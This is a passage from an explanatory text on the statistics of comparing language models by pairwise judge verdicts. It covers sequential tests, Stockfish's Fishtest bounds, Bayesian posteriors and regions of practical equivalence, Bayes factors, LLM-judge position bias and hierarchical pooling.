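3. If the total reaches ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94, stop and accept the candidate. If it falls to −2.94, stop and reject it.

If the true win rate is 45% or 50%, this takes about 530 comparisons on average. A test with a fixed number of comparisons and the same error rates would need about 1,080. At the 56% win rate of the running example, the total would reach 2.94 after only about 170 comparisons. Some runs will take longer than the average, and if the candidate's true win rate is near 47.5%, the total can stay between the limits for much longer.

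These limits are valid because the evaluator sets them with repeated checking in mind, unlike the limits of an ordinary test. Someone who recalculates an ordinary 90% interval after every batch, and stops as soon as it fits inside the margin, will declare equivalence too often. Keeping a test valid under constant checking, however long the evaluation runs, requires many more questions. Kotawala found that it roughly doubled the number needed to establish a ranking on MMLU-Pro.

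Fishtest uses a generalized version of the sequential test. Each hypothesis specifies only the difference in strength, and the test fits the unknown frequencies of the five results to the data. The Chessprogramming Wiki lists Stockfish's non-regression bounds as −1.75 and 0.25 Elo. With error rates of 5%, as in the wiki's examples, a new version that is 1.75 Elo worse should pass only 5% of the time, and one that is 0.25 Elo better should pass 95% of the time. The lower bound therefore serves as the margin. Less strict tests use wider bounds, such as −10 and 0 for weaker engines, whose developers expect larger changes and can run fewer games.

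The bounds are in normalized Elo, Stockfish's term for a difference in strength measured relative to how much results vary from game to game, so the ordinary Elo formula doesn't convert them into win rates. When nearly every game in a match is a draw, results vary little, and the same normalized difference corresponds to a smaller difference in average score. Developers use this unit because it makes the expected length of a test depend only on the bounds, not on the share of draws or the choice of openings. Evaluators of language models face a similar problem, because testing for a fixed margin in the win rate takes fewer comparisons when the judge declares more ties.

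With these bounds, a version exactly as strong as the old one passes about 90% of the time, and one that is 0.75 worse passes half the time. A single loss of that size is negligible, but a project that repeatedly removes code can accumulate many such losses, even though each change passed its own test. The same can happen to a company that compares each new model only with the previous one. If five releases in a row each win 48% of comparisons with their predecessor, each is within a three-point margin, but under the Bradley–Terry model the fifth would win only 40% of comparisons with the original.

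## What does a Bayesian analysis add?

A Bayesian analysis gives the probabilities that the candidate is better, that it is worse, and that the two models are practically equivalent, none of which a p-value provides. The analysis can also include uncertainty about the null value, even when that uncertainty does not come from a sample. However, the evaluator must state what was plausible before seeing the data, and some conclusions depend heavily on that choice.

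### From prior to posterior

The analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each win rate is before the comparisons. The data turn it into a posterior, which describes how plausible each win rate is afterwards. For wins and losses, the usual prior is a beta distribution, because updating it takes only addition:

Beta(a, b) before the data → Beta(a + wins, b + losses) after the data

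Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats every win rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. In the running example, the posterior is Beta(561, 441), with a mean of 56.0% and a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The probability that the win rate exceeds 50% is above 0.999. The middle 95% of the posterior, called a credible interval, runs from 52.9% to 59.1%. The confidence interval had the same limits, but the credible interval lets the evaluator say that the true win rate lies between them with 95% probability, given the prior.

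A Beta(50, 50) prior represents an expectation that the contest will be close, and has about the same effect as adding 100 earlier comparisons that split evenly. In the running example it only lowers the estimate to 55.5%, but it matters more when data are scarce. Jansen's largest fine-tuned model won 61 of 100 comparisons. Switching from a uniform prior to Beta(50, 50) lowers its estimated win rate from 60.8% to 55.5%, and the probability that its true win rate exceeds 50% from 0.99 to 0.94. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019), a guide to statistics for language-processing research, advises researchers who use Bayesian methods to state their priors and, in most cases, justify them.

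If there are ties, the evaluator can replace the beta distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, which extends it to three outcomes. The evaluator adds the numbers of wins, ties and losses to the Dirichlet distribution's three parameters, then calculates the win rate from the updated distribution, counting each tie as half a win.

### A region instead of a point

A smooth posterior gives any single win rate, including exactly 50%, a probability of zero, so evaluators use a range instead. This range, called the region of practical equivalence, contains the win rates whose difference from the null value is too small to matter, and it plays the same role as the equivalence margin in TOST. Evaluators then calculate the posterior probability that the win rate is below, inside or above the region. The table uses a uniform prior, a region that extends five percentage points on either side of the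 null value, and the three null values from the TOST example.

| Null value | Worse by over 5 points | Equivalent | Better by over 5 points | TOST result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | under 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.74 | Not equivalent |
| 53% | under 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Not equivalent |
| 55% | under 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.005 | Equivalent |

TOST fails to establish equivalence in either of the first two rows, but the posterior probability of equivalence is fairly high with a null of 53% and low with a null of 50%.

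In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) urged machine learning researchers to replace significance tests with Bayesian analysis. Their main example compares two classifiers, naive Bayes and AODE, on 54 data sets, and treats them as equivalent when their accuracies differ by less than one percentage point. On one data set, the probability was 0.788 that AODE was better by more than a point, 0.126 that naive Bayes was better by that much, and 0.086 that the two were equivalent. On another, an ordinary test found a significant difference (p = 0.048), although the posterior for the difference was entirely within one point of zero.

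They then extended the comparison to all ten pairs of five classifiers, which gave 540 results. The ordinary test found no significant difference in 341. In 74 of these, the posterior probability of equivalence was above 0.95, and the other 267 remained undecided. In six of the 199 results with a significant difference, the classifiers were practically equivalent by the same rule.

These results are a better argument for using a region than for using Bayesian statistics. Benavoli and colleagues chose a prior that makes the posterior numerically the same as the distribution behind the ordinary t-test, so TOST with a one-point margin would have sorted most of the results the same way. In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) argue that running a standard test twice, once against a difference of +1 point and once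 against −1, cannot show equivalence, because failing to reject both proves nothing. They are right that failing to reject both proves nothing, but TOST requires the evaluator to reject both.

The posterior makes it easier to weigh the harm of a wrong decision against the harm of making no decision. If a wrong decision is 20 times as bad as no decision, it is worth deciding only when the chance of being wrong is below 1 in 20. Benavoli and colleagues use this ratio to derive the usual threshold of 0.95. A company that loses only three times as much from a wrong switch as from waiting could switch whenever the probability of being right is above 0.67.

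### When the null value is uncertain

So far the null value has been a known number, which it rarely is when the judge has biases. Suppose the evaluator believes that two equally good models would give the candidate 54% of the votes, with a standard deviation of two points. The posterior for the win rate has a mean of 56.0% and a standard deviation of 1.57 points. If the two uncertainties are independent and roughly normal, the difference has a mean of 2.0 points and a standard deviation of

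√(1.57² + 2²) = 2.54 points

The probability that the candidate is better is then about 0.78, compared with more than 0.999 if the null is exactly 50%. The probability that the difference is under three points is about 0.63. If the evaluator treated 54% as exact, the 0.78 and 0.63 would rise to 0.90 and 0.74.

An evaluator could get a standard deviation of two points from about 620 control pairs. The Bayesian result would then match the earlier test that compares two estimated rates, which would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.22. But a prior can also draw on published length effects for similar judges, or on an opinion about how much of a length effect is bias and how much is merit. As the padded and truncated answers showed, an evaluator can't determine that split from the verdicts alone.

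If the win rate stayed at 56%, even unlimited comparisons would raise the probability that the candidate is better only from 0.78 to 0.84. Control pairs or human votes would do more to establish whether it is better.

The evaluator may also have a belief about the size of the difference. New versions of a model often perform about as well as the old ones, and a normal prior centered on zero can express this. The table uses the same data and the same belief about the null.

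| Prior for the true difference | Probability that the candidate is better | Probability that the difference is under 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Normal, standard deviation 5 points | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Normal, standard deviation 2 points | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The last row comes close to a finding of equivalence, but mostly because its prior already gave a probability of 0.87 to a difference under three points. A report should therefore give the prior probability of equivalence and show the result under more than one reasonable prior.

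### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by how probable the observed data are under each. Suppose a candidate wins 530 of 1,000 comparisons. If the true win rate is exactly 50%, the probability of exactly 530 wins is 0.0042. To calculate the probability under the alternative hypothesis, that the win rate is not 50%, the evaluator must first choose a prior, which states how plausible each other win rate is. With a uniform prior, every count from 0 to 1,000 is equally probable, so 530 wins has a probability of 1/1,001, or 0.0010. The data then favor a win rate of exactly 50% by about 4 to 1.

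A uniform prior is unrealistic for two language models worth comparing, because it makes win rates like 5% or 95% as likely as 52%. A normal prior centered on 50% with a standard deviation of five percentage points is more realistic. Under that prior, the probability of 530 wins is 0.0065, and the data favor a difference by about 1.5 to 1.

The same 530 wins therefore produce four summaries that seem to disagree:

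| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test against 50% | p = 0.058 |
| Posterior with a uniform prior | Probability 0.97 that the win rate exceeds 50% |
| Bayes factor, uniform prior | 4 to 1 for exactly 50% |
| Bayes factor, normal prior | 1.5 to 1 for a difference |

The top two rows contain the same information. With a uniform prior and plenty of data, the probability of the more likely direction is about one minus half the p-value, which here is 1 − 0.029 = 0.971. This probability describes only which model is ahead, assuming they differ at least a little, whereas a Bayes factor measures the evidence for or against any difference at all.

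The prior matters far more for Bayes factors than for the posterior. Switching to the normal prior lowers the probability that the win rate exceeds 50% only from 0.97 to 0.96, but it reverses which hypothesis the Bayes factor favors. Kelter (2019) warns in *Blending the New Statistics with Mixture Modeling* that more data do not remove this sensitivity, and this is true of win rates. The normal prior is about eight times as dense near 50% as the uniform one, so in large samples with win rates near 50%, the two Bayes factors differ by a factor of about eight.

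Bayes factors and p-values also diverge as the data grow. A candidate with 50,300 wins in 100,000 has the same p-value of 0.058, but the Bayes factor with a uniform prior favors a win rate of exactly 50% by 42 to 1. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. An extremely wide prior has a similar effect, because the alternative spreads its predictions over so many outcomes that the Bayes factor tends to favor the null.

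A Bayes factor for exactly 50% makes most sense when exactly 50% is a serious possibility, such as when a company moves a model to new hardware. For models from different developers, a range is more realistic. Liao, Midya and Berg (2019), in *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)*, show that the Bayes factor for a range is the posterior odds divided by the prior odds. With 530 wins and a uniform prior, the probability that the win rate is within three points of 50% rises from 0.06 to 0.50, which is a Bayes factor of 16 to 1 for equivalence. With the normal prior, it rises from 0.45 to 0.57, which is a Bayes factor of 1.6 to 1.

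The two posterior probabilities, 0.50 and 0.57, are much closer together than the two Bayes factors. Liao and colleagues explain that widening the prior weakens the alternative's predictions but also lowers the prior probability of equivalence, and these effects largely cancel in the posterior. They recommend reporting the posterior probability itself.

Common thresholds for Bayes factors can make it far too easy to declare equivalence. Suppose the true win rate is 53%, at the edge of the three-point region, and the evaluator claims equivalence whenever the Bayes factor exceeds 10. With a uniform prior and 1,000 comparisons, the evaluator will claim equivalence about 61% of the time.

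### Estimating a judge's position effect

*BayesJudge*, from October 2026, treats the judge's bias as an unknown to be estimated. The model gives each pair of answers a preference strength θ and a separate term for ties, and gives each judge a position bias β, which is positive if the judge favors the answer shown first. The log-odds that the judge picks answer A over B are 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when A comes second. This is the Davidson–Beaver approach with 2β as the position effect, so judging pairs in both orders separates β from θ. Because the judge returns a label, not log-odds, estimating β takes many swapped pairs. The Bayesian version adds a posterior for each bias and carries its uncertainty into the verdict on each pair.

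The paper estimates β for three judges on pairs of news summaries. The table converts each estimate into the share of decided comparisons that the second of two equal summaries would win. It also shows how often each judge picked the same position in both orders.

| Judge | β | Win rate of the second summary | Picked first both times | Picked second both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 55% | 38 | 68 |
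| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 76% | 27 | 273 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 99% | 1 | 794 |

The credible interval for DeepSeek-V4-Flash includes zero, and the paper calls this judge effectively unaffected by position. However, a sign test on the raw counts, 68 against 38, gives z = 2.9, which suggests a small but real bias. The paper also suggests that combining the judges helps because their opposing biases cancel, but all three estimates have the same sign, so any canceling must come from the swapped orders.

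The model should include position bias, as Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts illustrate. Their position effect is so strong that averaging both orders would leave even a clearly better candidate with a win rate close to 50%, and after enough comparisons a beta posterior would be tightly concentrated there. A model with a position term accounts for how little information these verdicts carry about quality, so its posterior for the quality difference stays wide.

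*BayesJudge* has two limitations that matter for choosing a null. It models position bias but not length or style bias, so without the extension the paper sketches, a judge's preference for long answers would end up in θ and look like quality. The result also depends on whose labels the model gives more weight. In the main experiment, adding GPT-4o-mini's verdicts to the human ones raised the accuracy of predicting a left-out expert's labels from 43.7% to 65.3%, but lowered it for crowdworkers from 68.9% to 42.3%. The paper attributes this to the judge's verdicts pulling the inferred consensus towards the experts' idea of quality.

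### Pooling across tasks

A hierarchical model estimates several related quantities together, such as the win rates on ten kinds of task. Suppose a candidate wins 56% of comparisons overall and 68 of 100 on coding. The 68% has a standard error of about five points, and the best result out of ten is probably partly luck. The hierarchical estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × task's own win rate + (1 − w) × overall win rate

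w = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + sampling variance)

If true win rates vary across tasks with a standard deviation of five percentage points, w is 0.5 and the estimate for coding is 62%. If they vary by only two points, w is 0.14 and the estimate is 57.7%. The model estimates the variation between tasks from the data.

Corani and colleagues tested this approach in simulations with known differences between classifiers. Pooling cut the average squared error by about half with five data sets and by two-thirds with 50. They also simulated classifiers whose true average difference was half a point, inside the one-point region. With 50 data sets, a standard signed-rank test was significant about 25% of the time, while the hierarchical model classed the two as equivalent about 40% of the time and never as different. However, the hierarchical model had lower power to detect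 differences just outside the region.

Hierarchical models also suit repeated judgments by the same people. *LearnLM* (2024), a study of AI tutors, used them because each expert rated each system several times, and treating those ratings as independent would have made the results look too certain.

A natural choice for win rates is the Bayesian Bradley–Terry model that Wainer (2022) proposes in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*. It puts a prior on the strengths of all the models being compared and sets the region of equivalence on the probability that one beats another, so the region has the same meaning whatever the underlying metric. *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models For Molecular Representation Learning* (2025) uses the Bradley–Terry model to compare models by the number of data sets on which each wins.

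Pooling adds assumptions that can change the answer. Benavoli and colleagues compared AODE with a decision tree, J48, using two Bayesian methods on the same data with the same one-point region. One method used only the average difference on each data set and gave AODE a 0.91 probability of being practically better. The hierarchical model, which also allows for the noise in each average, gave 0.46, with 0.51 for equivalence. The hierarchical figures are probabilities that each outcome is the *most likely* one on a new data set, so even a probability of 1.00 for equivalence doesn't mean that the classifiers are certain to be equivalent on the next data set.

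### When TOST and the posterior agree

With a flat prior, a known null value and plenty of data, TOST and the posterior rule nearly always agree. TOST requires each tail outside the margin to be below 5%, while the posterior rule requires a probability above 0.95 inside the margin, so the two tails together must be below 5%. When the estimate is closer to one edge of the region, the further tail is usually negligible and the rules coincide. They differ most when the estimate is at the null value, where TOST requires a margin of at least 1.645 standard errors and the posterior rule requires 1.96.

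Under a popular but stricter Bayesian rule, we declare equivalence only if the whole 95% credible interval fits inside the equivalence region. In the earlier case, where the null of 55% came from 1,000 control pairs and the margin was five points, TOST passed narrowly and the posterior probability of equivalence is 0.96. But the 95% interval runs from −3.4 to +5.4 points, past the five-point margin, so the result is undecided under the stricter rule.

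Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, compared the methods in 1,836 simulated settings, with 25,000 data sets in each. They adjusted the Bayesian thresholds until every method had the same maximum false positive rate. The interval rule, Bayes factors and a frequentist equivalence test then declared equivalence almost equally often, whatever the prior. TOST had less power only in small samples. Without the adjustment, the 95% interval rule had a false positive rate well below 5%, while Bayes factor thresholds of 3 and 10 had rates above 60% in one of the settings Linde and colleagues had studied.

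### The dispute over Bayesian methods

Supporters of Bayesian analysis argue persuasively that a manager who asks whether a candidate is better wants the probability that it is, 0.78, not the chance of surprising data under a hypothesis that nobody believes. The contrast is sharper in small samples, for which Campbell and Gustafson recommend a frequentist test that is more powerful than TOST. With 100 comparisons and a margin of five points, this test would declare equivalence if the candidate won exactly 50. Its long-run false positive rate stays under 5%, since a model with a true win rate of 55% gets exactly 50 wins only 4.8% of the time. Yet with a uniform prior, the posterior probability of equivalence after 50 wins is just 0.69, which few people would call good evidence.

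Critics reply that a posterior has no guaranteed false positive rate. Suppose the null is exactly 50% and an evaluator uses the prior that expects differences of about two points. If the true difference is three points, at the edge of the equivalence region, 1,000 comparisons will give a posterior probability of equivalence above 0.95 about 18% of the time. This error rate matters to a regulator, or to customers who don't share the developer's prior. The posterior is calibrated in a different sense, because claims made with 95% probability are right 95% of the time if true differences follow the prior, though nobody can guarantee that they do.

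The same disagreement arises over when to stop collecting comparisons. Benavoli and colleagues consider it an advantage that the posterior doesn't depend on the evaluator's plans for collecting data. But an evaluator with a uniform prior who checks after every comparison, and stops once the probability of a lead exceeds 0.95, will eventually claim a lead even if the true win rate is exactly 50%.

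The region of equivalence is as arbitrary as the margin in TOST. Corani and colleagues say that no limits are uniquely correct and suggest showing results for several widths. Researchers who compare language models have chosen very different regions. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) uses a region of 0.01 on each metric's own scale and calls a comparison unresolved if no outcome has a probability above 0.95. *SELU* (2025), a benchmark of software engineering tasks, sets the region at a tenth of the standardized difference observed between the two models. Taken literally, this rule narrows the region as the models' scores get closer and leaves no region at all if their average scores are identical.

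Some researchers combine the two approaches. Arawjo uses Bayesian intervals in evalstats but chooses its default methods by how well they perform in repeated simulations. An evaluator can test a prior on the null value in the same way, by simulating comparisons with the true difference at the edge of the equivalence region, under several plausible judge biases, and counting how often the analysis produces a false finding of equivalence.
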